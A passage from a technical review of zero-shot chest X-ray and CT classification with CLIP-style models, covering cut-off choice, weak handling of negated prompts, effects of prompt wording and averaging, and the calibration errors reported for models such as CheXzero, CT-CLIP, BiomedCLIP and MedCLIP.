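The average MCC was 0.523 for CheXzero and 0.530 for the radiologists. They did not differ significantly in average MCC or average F1, though CheXzero's F1 was significantly higher for an enlarged heart and significantly lower for atelectasis. With 500 images, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average F1 runs from 0.038 in the radiologists' favour to 0.018 in CheXzero's.

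Tiu and colleagues chose the cut-offs for CheXzero that gave the best MCC on labelled validation images. They used the same images to select ten saved versions of the model, then averaged those versions' scores. The best single version had an AUC of 0.878, almost as high as that of the averaged scores, but its F1 was only 0.563.

A larger test used 39,053 radiologist-labelled X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. CheXzero reached an AUC of at least 0.700 for 38 of the 57 findings that each appeared in more than 50 images, including 6 with an AUC of at least 0.900. The AUC was 0.958 for pleural effusion, 0.789 for pneumonia and 0.766 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest).

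Tiu and colleagues describe the positive share as the probability that the disease is present, but they did not report its calibration. All the results above would be the same if every score and cut-off were divided by ten.

### CT-CLIP and three-dimensional scans

Hamamci and colleagues used the same procedure for CT-CLIP, which scores 18 abnormalities on a chest CT scan. They tried seven pairs of sentences in the kind of language radiologists use and kept the pair that performed best, "{Abnormality} is present." and "{Abnormality} is not present."

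*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* lists CT-CLIP's results beside those of random guessing. CT-RATE comes from the Istanbul hospital that supplied the training data, and RAD-ChestCT comes from the United States. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) took the CT-CLIP figures from the original paper:

| Test set | Scores | AUC | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Precision |
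|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE | CT-CLIP | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.668 | 0.323 |
| CT-RATE | Random | 0.500 | 0.566 | 0.507 | 0.189 |
| RAD-ChestCT | CT-CLIP | 0.629 | 0.637 | 0.592 | 0.335 |
| RAD-ChestCT | Random | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.506 | 0.245 |

CT-CLIP's F1 of 0.707 isn't directly comparable to CheXzero's 0.606 because Hamamci and colleagues used a weighted F1, which also counts correct reports that a finding is absent. Most scans lack most of the 18 abnormalities, so even random scores reach a weighted F1 of 0.566. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports CT-CLIP's F1 for present findings alone, which was 0.65 for calcified artery walls, 0.33 for an enlarged heart and 0.27 for medical material such as tubes and implants. CT-CLIP's precision in the table is also low, with about two-thirds of its positive decisions wrong on average.

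These decisions also relied on labels, because for every test set Hamamci and colleagues used a labelled tenth of the scans to choose a cut-off for each abnormality. A hospital without labelled scans of its own could not reproduce the accuracy or F1 figures.

In their main result, CT-CLIP beat CT-Net, a conventional classifier that they trained on CT-RATE labels. Its mean AUC was higher by 0.102 on CT-RATE, 0.085 on RAD-ChestCT and 0.087 on scans from a Pittsburgh hospital. But CT-Net was a weak baseline, since subtracting these gains from CT-CLIP's scores gives it a mean AUC of about 0.63 on CT-RATE and 0.54 on RAD-ChestCT. Newer zero-shot models have also overtaken CT-CLIP. *EXACT* (2026) reports an AUC between 0.822 and 0.837 on CT-RATE for its own model. In *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026), CT-CLIP did little better than chance on scans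 from PMBB, a biobank in Pennsylvania, with an AUC of 0.548 for lung nodules and 0.529 for lung opacity.

*Sparse Concept Channels* also tested the prompt pairs on Pillar-0, another CT model, and got an AUC of 0.682 on CT-RATE. A classifier trained with labels on features from the same, unchanged image encoder reached 0.833, so those features contained much more information about the abnormalities than could be extracted with the prompt pairs.

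### What happens when "no" has little effect

The negative prompt is a likely weak point because "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" share their most informative word, and a text encoder may give them almost the same embedding. The disease name then adds nearly the same amount to both logits and cancels out when the software subtracts one from the other.

The table shows the effect of this on two invented patients at a logit scale of 100. The gap is the positive prompt's cosine similarity minus the negative prompt's.

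| Text encoder | Gap, patient with pneumonia | Gap, healthy patient | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the prompts well | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Barely separates them | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Barely separates them, with an offset | −0.024 | −0.028 | 0.08 and 0.06 |
| Gives them the same embedding | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In the first three rows, the sick patient scores higher, so the ranking is perfect. But in the second row the scores suggest that the model barely distinguishes the patients, and in the third they suggest that neither has pneumonia.

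An offset like the one in the third row can arise because the word "no" changes an embedding in ways unrelated to pneumonia. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, counted the most frequent reports in the MIMIC training data. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" was the entire text of 15,829 reports, while "No evidence of pneumonia" was the entire text of 1,014. A model trained on such reports may learn to associate "no" with normal X-rays in general. The prompt "no pneumonia" would then match any healthy-looking X-ray well and one showing a different disease badly.

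Several groups have tested how well medical models handle negation. In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) built multiple-choice questions from 6,965 chest X-ray examinations. Each question had a negated version, with a phrase such as "No pneumonia is seen", and an equivalent positive version, with a phrase such as "Aerated alveoli are seen" (the lung's air sacs contain air). All seven medical models, including BiomedCLIP and MedCLIP, chose the right description less often in the negated version. The gap for the original CLIP was 15.4 percentage points.

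Ko and Park edited real reports to deny a finding visible on the X-ray, then measured how often a model gave the true report a higher score than the altered one. On MIMIC reports, existing models did so between 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and 78%. This test is harder than comparing two short prompts because the two reports share most of their sentences.

The most direct evidence comes from Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*. They scored X-rays with "There is [disease]" alone, with "There is no [disease]" alone, and with a softmax over both. The AUC for the negative prompt measures how well it picks out patients who don't have the disease. On 22,433 images from ChestXray14, a public collection with labels for 14 diseases, the results before any retraining were:

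| Model | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.773 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.602 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.562 |

An AUC of 0.242 is far worse than guessing. Given one patient with a disease and one without, KAD matches "There is no [disease]" more strongly to the patient who has it about three times out of four. The match evidently depends on the disease name and very little on the "no". This also explains why adding the negative prompt lowered the AUC. Suppose a disease raises the positive logit by 5 and the negative logit by 4. The difference between them rises by only 1, and small irrelevant variations in either logit can hide it. Across the three models and four X-ray collections, the combined score ranked patients worse than the positive prompt alone in 10 of 12 cases.

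These three models use cross-attention, extra layers that relate parts of the image to parts of the text before producing a score, rather than simply comparing two embeddings, so the numbers may not apply to CheXzero or CT-CLIP. CheXzero's average AUC of 0.889 shows that prompt pairs can work well with plain cosine similarity. Still, a department that only wants to rank patients should test the positive prompt by itself. It can't get a probability from that prompt alone, because a softmax over one prompt always gives 1.

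### How far retraining helps

A small study, *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, December 2025), focused on one finding, pleural effusion. The researchers retrained the text encoder of Stanford's CheXagent model on 230 X-rays, half of which showed an effusion. They then used 99 prompts to search 70 test X-rays and checked whether the ten best matches fitted each prompt. Before retraining, the model often returned X-rays with an effusion when the prompt was for X-rays without one.

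Ordinary contrastive training improved accuracy on negated prompts by about 10%. A second version, which contrasted every training example with an opposite prompt and an X-ray showing the opposite condition, improved it by nearly 15%. Both versions became slightly less accurate on positive prompts. The study tested only one finding on 70 images, so it provides little evidence about other diseases. It also measured image search rather than the scores from prompt pairs.

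Larger studies achieved bigger gains on tests of negation, but these gains didn't always improve diagnosis. Ko and Park added falsely negated reports to the training data as mismatches, and their baseline model's accuracy at choosing the true report rose from 75% to 97%. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, such as spotting sentences that looked out of place, so they ran a second test in which they deleted the finding from the report instead of negating it. On this test, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.7%. The AUC for zero-shot classification barely changed, going from 0.812 to 0.820 for pneumonia and from 0.743 to 0.741 for pneumothorax. When Ko and Park also gave partial credit for reports with similar content, as MedCLIP does, the AUC rose to 0.864 for pneumonia and 0.856 for pneumothorax.

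Abbasi and colleagues retrained CLIP on X-ray descriptions in which they had changed the presence, location or severity of a finding. They adjusted the text encoder most in the layers that had the most influence on negation. The gap between positive and negated wording shrank from 15.4 to 2.8 points. But when they classified CheXpert images with "There is" and "There is no" prompts, the AUC rose only from 0.842 to 0.861. The starting AUC is surprisingly high, given that the MedCLIP team found that the original CLIP did no better than guessing at telling CheXpert conditions apart.

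Kim and Lee reported the largest improvement in classification. They turned the ChestXray14 labels into multiple-choice questions and trained models to choose between positive, negative and mixed statements. The AUC for both prompts together rose from 0.602 to 0.827 for KAD, from 0.562 to 0.825 for MedKLIP and from 0.773 to 0.849 for CARZero. The negative prompt alone became almost as good as the positive one.

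The training needs disease labels, which zero-shot classification is meant to avoid. It can also reduce performance on images from other sources. On CheXpert, CARZero's AUC with the positive prompt fell from 0.923 to 0.896, and its combined score fell from 0.903 to 0.898. On Open-I, another public X-ray collection, KAD's AUC with the positive prompt fell from 0.835 to 0.789. On PadChest, CARZero's combined score rose from 0.810 to 0.825, but MedKLIP's fell from 0.533 to 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

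### Why 0.5 is usually a poor cut-off

A score of 0.5 means the image matches both prompts equally well. It corresponds to a 50% probability of disease only if the two prompts are equally easy to match and half of the patients have the disease. Changing the logit scale can't fix a bad cut-off at 0.5, because a logit difference of zero stays zero at any scale.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Bigger Mean Better?*, measured how much the cut-off matters for BiomedCLIP. They wrote five prompts per class, averaged each class's prompt embeddings, and compared each X-ray with the disease and normal averages. They first chose the class that matched better, equivalent to a cut-off of 0.5, and then used a labelled validation set to find the cut-off with the highest F1.

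| Task | Cut-off | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.5 | 0.923 | 76.6% | 0.775 |
| Pneumonia | 0.076 | 0.923 | 85.4% | 0.884 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.5 | 0.857 | 65.3% | 0.481 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.020 | 0.857 | 77.9% | 0.768 |

The tuberculosis test set had about 199 X-rays, roughly half of them from patients with the disease. Based on its accuracy and F1, BiomedCLIP detected only about 32 of 101 tuberculosis cases at a cut-off of 0.5, with no false alarms. At a cut-off of 0.020, it detected about 73 and raised 16 false alarms. In the pneumonia test, detected cases rose from 251 to 347.

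BiomedCLIP missed tuberculosis cases because its embeddings matched most of the X-rays from patients with the disease to "normal" better than to "tuberculosis", as shown by the score of 0.020, which corresponds to a cosine gap of −0.039 at a logit scale of 100. The equal priors can't explain the missed cases, because half of the patients had tuberculosis. The word "no" wasn't necessarily the cause either, since Tong and colleagues contrasted the disease with a normal X-ray.

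The 0.020 cut-off is uncertain because it comes from a validation set of only about 66 X-rays. It is also the lowest value in the range that Tong and colleagues give as an example of their search, 0.02 to 0.98, so an even lower cut-off might have done better.

### A better cut-off doesn't make a better probability

The procedure that Tong and colleagues call "calibration" changed only the threshold at which a score counts as positive. The scores stayed the same, so their expected calibration error would too. After the adjustment, the software would diagnose pneumonia in a patient while displaying a probability of 8%.

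The low cut-offs suggest that BiomedCLIP's scores were badly calibrated and probably much too low for many of these patients. If probabilities are well calibrated, the cut-off that gives the best F1 is half of that F1. That would be about 0.44 for pneumonia and 0.38 for tuberculosis, far above the cut-offs that Tong and colleagues found.

A developer could hide the problem by adding 2.5 to every logit difference in the pneumonia test. A score of 0.076 would become 0.5, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would work. The new scores would look more plausible but still wouldn't be calibrated, because the developer would have chosen the shift to maximise F1, not to match the observed frequency of pneumonia.

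The best cut-off also depends on the goal. Tong and colleagues maximised F1, Tiu and colleagues maximised MCC, and Hamamci and colleagues picked a point near the upper left corner of the ROC curve, where a model finds many true cases with few false alarms. These rules can produce different cut-offs from the same scores, and none of them accounts for whether missing a case of tuberculosis is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. With a calibrated probability, a doctor can weigh those harms for each patient.

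To find out what a score of 0.08 means, a hospital has to collect labelled X-rays with scores close to 0.08 and count how many show pneumonia. If 60 out of 100 do, the software should display 0.60.

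## How the wording of a prompt changes the probability

Changing a prompt from "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" to "findings suggesting pneumonia" can change every patient's score, even with the same images and model. So when a hospital works out what a score of 0.08 means, the answer holds only for the prompts that produced that score.

### Prompts as the weights of a classifier

Write v for the image embedding and u₁ and u₂ for the embeddings of two class prompts. All three have length 1, so each cosine similarity is a dot product, and the difference between the two logits is

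z₁ − z₂ = s·v·u₁ − s·v·u₂ = s·v·(u₁ − u₂)

The logistic function turns this difference into the probability of the first class. Logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, has the same form. It applies the logistic function to w·v + b and learns the weights w and intercept b from labelled images. In a zero-shot classifier, the text encoder supplies the weights, s·(u₁ − u₂), and the intercept is zero.

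An image scores 0.5, on the boundary between the two classes, when its embedding is at right angles to u₁ − u₂, the difference between the two prompt embeddings. Rewording a prompt can change the direction of u₁ − u₂, which tilts the boundary, and its length, which changes how steeply confidence rises on either side of the boundary.

If a new wording replaces u₁ with u₁′, the logit difference changes by s·v·(u₁′ − u₁). This change depends on the image, so the same rewording can raise the probability for one patient and lower it for another. In the invented example below, both patients' images have a cosine of 0.25 with the pleural effusion prompt, and the logit scale is 100.

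| Pneumonia prompt | Cosine, patient A | Cosine, patient B | Pneumonia scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.88 and 0.73 |
| "findings suggesting pneumonia" | 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.27 and 0.82 |

The new wording reverses the prediction for patient A and makes the model more confident about patient B. It also changes which patient has the higher score, so it can change the AUC. With two classes, changing the logit scale can't reverse a prediction or change which patient has the higher score.

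### Nearly identical prompts limit the confidence

The distance between two embeddings of length 1 follows from their cosine similarity:

|u₁ − u₂|² = 1 + 1 − 2·u₁·u₂ = 2(1 − cos(u₁, u₂))

Because v has length 1, its dot product with another vector can't be larger than that vector's length. Therefore

|v·(u₁ − u₂)| ≤ √(2(1 − cos(u₁, u₂)))

The table illustrates this at a logit scale of 100. The "highest possible confidence" column assumes the image embedding points in exactly the same direction as u₁ − u₂. The last column assumes a cosine of 0.044 between them, a typical size for random directions in 512 dimensions.

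| Cosine between the prompts | Largest logit difference | Highest possible confidence | Confidence for a typical random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44.7 | above 0.9999 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.9999 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The strict limit matters only when the encoder barely distinguishes the two prompts, which can happen when they differ only by the word "no". But the last column shows that confidence falls as the prompts become more similar, long before the limit applies, unless the image embedding aligns well with the small difference between the prompt embeddings.

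The same bound limits how far a paraphrase can move the logit. If the embeddings of the old and new wordings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the logit can move by up to 14.1, though a change in a typical random direction would move it by about 0.6. That smaller shift would still turn a score of 0.88 into 0.93 or 0.80, depending on its sign.

### Templates, terms and descriptions

The shortest prompt is the name of the disease. Developers usually put the name into a template, and the templates vary even within a single paper. Ko and Park compared "Findings suggesting pneumonia" with "No evidence of pneumonia" for one collection of X-rays, and "There is pneumothorax" with "There is no pneumothorax" for another. A difference in AUC between the two collections could therefore come partly from the wording.

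An early chest X-ray paper, *Breaking with Fixed Set Pathology Recognition through Report-Guided Contrastive Training* (2022), compared prompts containing only the disease name with more detailed templates that combined a synonym for the disease, an adverb, a verb such as "indicates", and sometimes a location. The detailed templates performed better overall, perhaps because they look more like sentences from a radiology report.

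The choice of term matters for a similar reason. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" mean the same thing, but a text encoder places them close together only if it learned to do so from its training texts. If radiologists rarely use a term in their reports, few training images are paired with it, and its embedding may be a poor guide to what the disease looks like.

Longer prompts can describe visual signs, as the COVID-19 prompts in MedCLIP did. This can help when the disease's name was not in the model's training data, but each added detail narrows what the prompt describes. A description of pneumonia in the right lung may be a poor match for an image showing it in the left lung.

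Small changes to the question used to obtain the descriptions can also affect accuracy. In *A ChatGPT Aided Explainable Framework for Zero-Shot Medical Image Diagnosis* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT which visual features distinguish each diagnosis and used the answers to classify images with the original CLIP. They compared a plain question with a longer one that began with "According to published literature" and asked for "medical" features. Across three versions of CLIP and five image collections, the longer question gave higher accuracy in six cases, lower in six and the same in three. The largest difference was on IDRID, a collection of eye images, where the accuracy of one CLIP version was 33.0% with the plain question and 7.8% with the longer one.

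### Averaging several prompts

Developers often write several prompts for each class and average their embeddings, so that the result depends less on any single wording. But averaging embeddings of length 1 gives a shorter vector. If two embeddings have cosine similarity c, their average has length √((1 + c)/2), which is about 0.95 when c is 0.8.

The usual procedure scales the average back to length 1. If a developer forgets this step, every logit for that class is about 5% too small, as if the logit scale were 95 instead of 100. With M prompts and an average cosine of c between them, the length is

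√((1 + (M − 1)·c) / M)

so the effect grows with the number of prompts. Five prompts with an average cosine of 0.8 give a length of 0.92.

A uniform 5% reduction would do little harm, but the lengths can differ between classes. Suppose five pneumonia prompts are much alike, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.9, and five prompts for a normal X-ray are more varied, with an average of 0.6. The averaged embeddings then have lengths of 0.96 and 0.82. An X-ray with a cosine of 0.27 to both should get a pneumonia score of 0.5. Without rescaling, the logits are 25.9 and 22.3, and the score is 0.97 only because the pneumonia prompts are less varied.

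Averaging the logits of the separate prompts has the same effect, because the average of s·v·u over several prompts equals s·v times the average embedding. Averaging the probabilities gives yet another result. If one wording gives a logit difference of 4 and another gives 0, the average difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two separate probabilities, 0.98 and 0.50, is 0.74.

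*C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested logit averaging on 11 datasets of photographs, using two versions of the original CLIP. It compared the template "a photo of a" with an average over four templates that differed only in using "photo" or "picture" and "a" or "the".

| CLIP version | Prompts | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | One | 55.9% | 5.61% |
| ResNet-50 | Four, averaged | 57.1% | 5.58% |
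| ViT-B/16 | One | 63.7% | 4.43% |
| ViT-B/16 | Four, averaged | 64.2% | 5.82% |

Averaging made both versions slightly more accurate, but it didn't make their probabilities more reliable. ResNet-50's average ECE hardly changed, because large decreases on three collections offset increases on the other eight. For ViT-B/16, the ECE rose on nine of the 11 collections.

Averaging prompts also can't remove an error they all share, such as a misleading disease name. The very low cut-offs that Tong and colleagues found for BiomedCLIP came from averaged prompts.

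### Prompt styles on chest X-rays

The first systematic test of prompt style in medical zero-shot classification dates from 2024. Wang, Liu and Arcucci (2024), in *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?*, had the language model GPT-4o write prompts for 15 diseases in six styles:

- the name of the disease
- a list of its main signs on an X-ray
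- a breakdown of visual attributes such as shape, border and location
- a description in plain English
- a description in the style of a radiologist
- a description in the style of a medical record

One study left three published models unchanged and replaced only the prompts, testing them on 15 diseases. Fourteen of these appear in MIMIC-CXR, a dataset all three models were trained on, and the other, COVID-19, does not. For the 14 diseases in MIMIC-CXR, the AUC fell by an average of 10.17% when the prompt style differed from the one each model normally uses.

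| Model | Usual prompt | Change in AUC with other styles, known diseases | AUC for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | "Findings suggesting" and the disease name | Between +0.16% and −2.5% | 0.538 with the name, at most 0.524 with other styles |
| MedKLIP | A short description | −18.48% with plain English, the most similar style | 0.511 with the name, 0.631 with the medical-record style |
| KAD | The disease name | Between −11.2% and −13.38% | 0.550 with the name, at most 0.564 with other styles |

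BioViL's apparent robustness reflects its low average AUC for the known diseases, only 0.588, which left little room for a worse prompt to reduce it. KAD averaged 0.780 with its usual prompts. It was the only one of the three models trained on bare disease names, and every longer prompt style made it perform worse. MedKLIP was trained on descriptions and was the only model that improved much with them on COVID-19. This suggests that a prompt works best when it resembles the training texts, and that more medical detail doesn't help by itself.

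Some of the styles changed the meaning as well as the wording. The medical-record prompt for atelectasis placed the collapse in the left lower lobe and mentioned a blocked airway, which is wrong for many patients with atelectasis. Part of the fall in AUC may therefore come from these details rather than the wording. MedKLIP and KAD also use cross-attention, so only BioViL is a linear classifier of the kind described above.

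Luo, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *KEPIL*, showed that training can make a model less sensitive to wording. They trained a chest X-ray model on prompts that state that a finding is present, define it and describe how it looks. They tested it on prompts from three chatbots, including paraphrases and prompts with typing errors, missing words or wrong punctuation. KEPIL's AUC fell less than that of competing models. Its AUC was lowest with the bare name of the finding, higher with a definition and highest with a full description. This is the opposite of KAD's result, but it fits the same explanation, because KEPIL was trained on full descriptions. KEPIL also uses cross-attention, so it is not a plain CLIP-style model either.

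Both studies measured how prompts affect ranking, but neither measured calibration, so they don't show whether a prompt style that preserves the AUC also preserves the probabilities.

### Similar accuracy, different calibration

Tests on photographs provide direct evidence that the prompt affects calibration. Yoon and colleagues ran CLIP with 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for the original model, such as "a blurry photo of a [class name]" and "a sketch of the [class name]". Templates with similar accuracy often had clearly different expected calibration errors (ECEs). Yoon and colleagues found the same when they extended the test to 320 templates and 11 image collections.

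They then looked for a property of the text embeddings that could explain the difference. Their measure, the average text feature dispersion, takes the class embeddings for one template, finds their average and computes the mean distance of the classes from it:

dispersion = (1/K) Σₖ |uₖ − ū|

Here K is the number of classes and ū is the average embedding. With two classes, the dispersion is half the distance |u₁ − u₂| in the bound on confidence.

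Yoon and colleagues compared templates whose accuracy was within 3% of the best for each dataset. Templates with higher dispersion tended to have lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16. "A toy" and "this is a photo of" were among the well-calibrated templates, while "the nearest shape in this image is" was poorly calibrated. The team suspects that very descriptive templates add so much shared content that the class names influence the embeddings less.

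Average dispersion can be fairly high even when two classes have almost identical embeddings, which is a problem in medicine. For example, the embeddings of the prompts for pneumonia and consolidation might be very close together while the embedding of the prompt for a normal X-ray is far from both. *O-TPT* (2025) and *A-TPT* (2025), two later papers on photographs, argue that dispersion alone is not enough. *O-TPT* reports that prompts with a lower ECE have lower cosine similarities between pairs of classes, and proposes pushing the class embeddings towards right angles to each other. *A-TPT* instead proposes maximizing the smallest angle between any two classes, which directly addresses the pneumonia example.

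When developers choose prompts, better accuracy does not reliably indicate better calibration. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) evaluated 84 zero-shot CLIP models on photographs in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* and found that prompts written by a language model improved accuracy but did not necessarily improve calibration.

### Does spreading the prompts apart make the model overconfident?

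The correlation seems to conflict with the bound. If prompts that are close together keep the confidence down, they should protect against overconfidence, yet Yoon and colleagues found that such prompts have a higher ECE.

The expected calibration error (ECE) counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so the same change in the prompts can help one model and harm another. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its average confidence is 60%. Spreading the prompts apart could raise its confidence to 70% and close the gap. If its average confidence were already 75%, raising it to 85% would widen the gap from 5 to 15 percentage points.

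*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2024) proves for a simple two-class model that average confidence rises when the logits vary more. In its experiments with learned prompts, training pushed the class embeddings apart and raised confidence for all classes, including those without training images. Accuracy on those classes hardly changed, so the model became overconfident about them. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also links small gaps between logits to underconfidence and inflated gaps to overconfidence.

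The logit difference between two classes equals the scale s times the distance between their prompt embeddings, u₁ and u₂, times the cosine between the image embedding v and u₁ − u₂. At a scale of 100, two prompts with a cosine of 0.9 allow a logit difference of up to 44.7, but a confidence of 0.99 needs only 4.6. Clustered prompts can therefore still produce overconfident predictions if the small differences between them line up with the image embedding.

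Yoon and colleagues adjusted the prompt for each test image to make the prediction more decisive. This moved the class embeddings closer together, which seems to have made the model overconfident. ViT-B/16's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.43% with the hand-written prompt to 11.6%. Adding a reward for spreading the class embeddings apart lowered it to 5.13%.

So the bound and the correlation are compatible, but dispersion is not a safe rule for choosing prompts, because a developer first has to know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and finding out requires labelled images. Levine and colleagues found that the best temperatures for two CLIP models were about 1.55 and 1.35. Values above 1 mean that both models were overconfident, so prompts that raised their confidence further would probably have made their calibration worse. Each model's best temperature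 was nearly the same for every prompt and image collection they tried, which suggests that ordinary changes of template may affect overall confidence less than the choice of model does.

### Seven templates for diabetic retinopathy

The closest medical test is in *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of calibration in medical image classification. The test used seven prompt templates to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. The templates ranged from the generic "a photo of a" to clinical wording such as "a color fundus photograph showing diabetic retinopathy severity level as", and two were worded like instructions to a chatbot.

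The team measured how much each template's ECE varied between image collections. It varied least for "A photo of a" and most for "The DR level is". On a related measure of calibration error that puts the same number of images in each bin, "The DR level is" had a standard deviation of 4.28 percentage points. The clinical template above had a low and stable ECE, so the results don't show that medical terms harm calibration.

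This experiment is only indirect evidence about zero-shot classification, because it used MaPLe, a version of CLIP that starts from a written template and then learns adjustments from labelled images. The results show how well each template works as a starting point for training, and a template that gives poor results after training might still work well when used as written. Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences. When Sharifdeen and colleagues repeated MaPLe's training with different random seeds, its ECE had a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points.

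No published study appears to have changed only the prompt on a frozen medical model and reported the expected calibration error (ECE). Such a study would need little computing, because the image embeddings don't depend on the prompt. A hospital with a few thousand labelled X-rays could compute the image embeddings once, then measure the ECE for hundreds of wordings by recomputing only the text embeddings and the softmax.

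## How well calibrated the zero-shot models are

On everyday photographs, CLIP models trained on very large datasets have an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 5%. Levine and colleagues tested nine models on three photograph datasets, with 10, 100 and 397 classes. Seven of the models were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and their average ECEs ranged from 3.2% to 6.7%. The other two were trained on only 12 million and 15 million image-text pairs, and their ECEs were 26.6% and 26.7%.

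The amount of training data probably explains most of this difference. Levine and colleagues tested three network designs, each trained on either 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs, and for every design the version with more data had the lower ECE. The two poorly calibrated models also used a different image encoder, ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 version of the original CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, had an average ECE of only 5.6% in the more recent test by Yoon and colleagues.

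Medical models are trained on far fewer images. BiomedCLIP was trained on about 15 million image-text pairs, as many as one of the poorly calibrated photograph models. QuiltNet was trained on about 1 million, although it started from a trained CLIP.

### Ten measurements on X-rays and tissue

In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*, Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) measured the zero-shot calibration of four medical models, then tried to improve it by learning new prompts. Two of their image collections, COVIDX and RSNA18, contain chest X-rays. The other three contain microscope images of stained tissue: Kather from colorectal cancer, DigestPath from the digestive system and PanNuke from many kinds of cancer.

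| Collection | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDX | BiomedCLIP | 84.4% | 95% | 10.7% | Overconfident |
| COVIDX | MedCLIP | 78.8% | 50% | 28.7% | Underconfident |
| RSNA18 | BiomedCLIP | 49.7% | 79% | 29.5% | Overconfident |
| RSNA18 | MedCLIP | 47.6% | 34% | 14.1% | Underconfident |
| Kather | PLIP | 57.8% | 74% | 16.3% | Overconfident |
| Kather | QuiltNet | 60.4% | 58% | 4.2% | Underconfident |
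| PanNuke | PLIP | 56.4% | 76% | 19.3% | Overconfident |
| PanNuke | QuiltNet | 55.6% | 79% | 23.9% | Overconfident |
| DigestPath | PLIP | 80.5% | 74% | 6.1% | Underconfident |
| DigestPath | QuiltNet | 53.4% | 73% | 19.9% | Overconfident |

Only two of the ten results fall within the range that Levine and colleagues found for the LAION models. BiomedCLIP has the largest calibration error, on RSNA18, where its average confidence is 79% but its accuracy is 50%.

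The table also shows that confidence depended little on accuracy. PLIP's average confidence was between 74% and 76% on all three tissue collections, while its accuracy ranged from 56% to 81%. It was therefore slightly underconfident on DigestPath and badly overconfident on PanNuke, mainly because it was more accurate on DigestPath. QuiltNet had its lowest confidence on the collection where it was most accurate. On DigestPath, the two models had almost the same confidence, but PLIP was right 81% of the time and QuiltNet 53%, so a hospital couldn't have used confidence to choose between them.

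The ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, and the two are equal when the model errs in the same direction in every confidence bin. They are almost equal in nine of the ten rows, so in each of those rows the model was either overconfident or underconfident at nearly every level of confidence. The exception is QuiltNet on Kather, where the ECE is 4.2% but the difference is 2.4 percentage points, so the model must have been overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

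Each collection had a single prompt template, and other wordings might have given different results. The template for PanNuke was "An H&E image patch of [class] skin tissue" (H&E is the standard stain). Most of PanNuke's images aren't of skin, so the prompt may have contributed to both models' large errors.

### What MVC-Bench adds

Sharifdeen and colleagues published a much larger comparison, MVC-Bench, in August 2026. It covers four versions of the original CLIP, plus BiomedCLIP, MedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet. It uses the five collections above and adds four of retina photographs, which the models grade for diabetic retinopathy. The team reports 1,638 runs.

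Most of those runs tested models after they were trained on labelled images or moved to images from another source. The zero-shot runs cover 42 combinations of model and collection. All eight models classified the four retina collections (32 combinations), but only MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP classified the two X-ray collections (4), and only PLIP and QuiltNet the three tissue collections (6). The total of 1,638 counts every combination three times, once for each random seed, but a new seed adds no information about a frozen model with a fixed prompt.

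Ten of the 42 results repeat the table above. The accuracy and ECE figures for X-rays are identical to two decimal places, and those for tissue differ by at most about half a percentage point. The agreement shows that the procedure gives stable results, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Ashshak Sharifdeen and Muhammad Haris Khan worked on both papers.

### MedCLIP's nearly equal probabilities

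MedCLIP's confidence of 50% on COVIDX and 34% on RSNA18 looks suspicious because it is close to an even split, which gives 50% for two classes and 33.3% for three. COVIDX has two classes, COVID and non-COVID. The original MedCLIP paper used a version of RSNA18 with two classes, pneumonia and normal, but the version that Basu and colleagues used must have had at least three, because the larger of two probabilities that sum to 1 can't be below 50%.

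A model's ECE is at least as large as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so its average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. For MedCLIP on the APTOS retina collection, that sum is 20.07%. Retinopathy has five grades, so confidence can't fall below 20%, and MedCLIP's average must lie between 20% and 20.07%. For the X-ray collections, subtracting the ECE from the accuracy gives a minimum average confidence, which matches the published averages after rounding.

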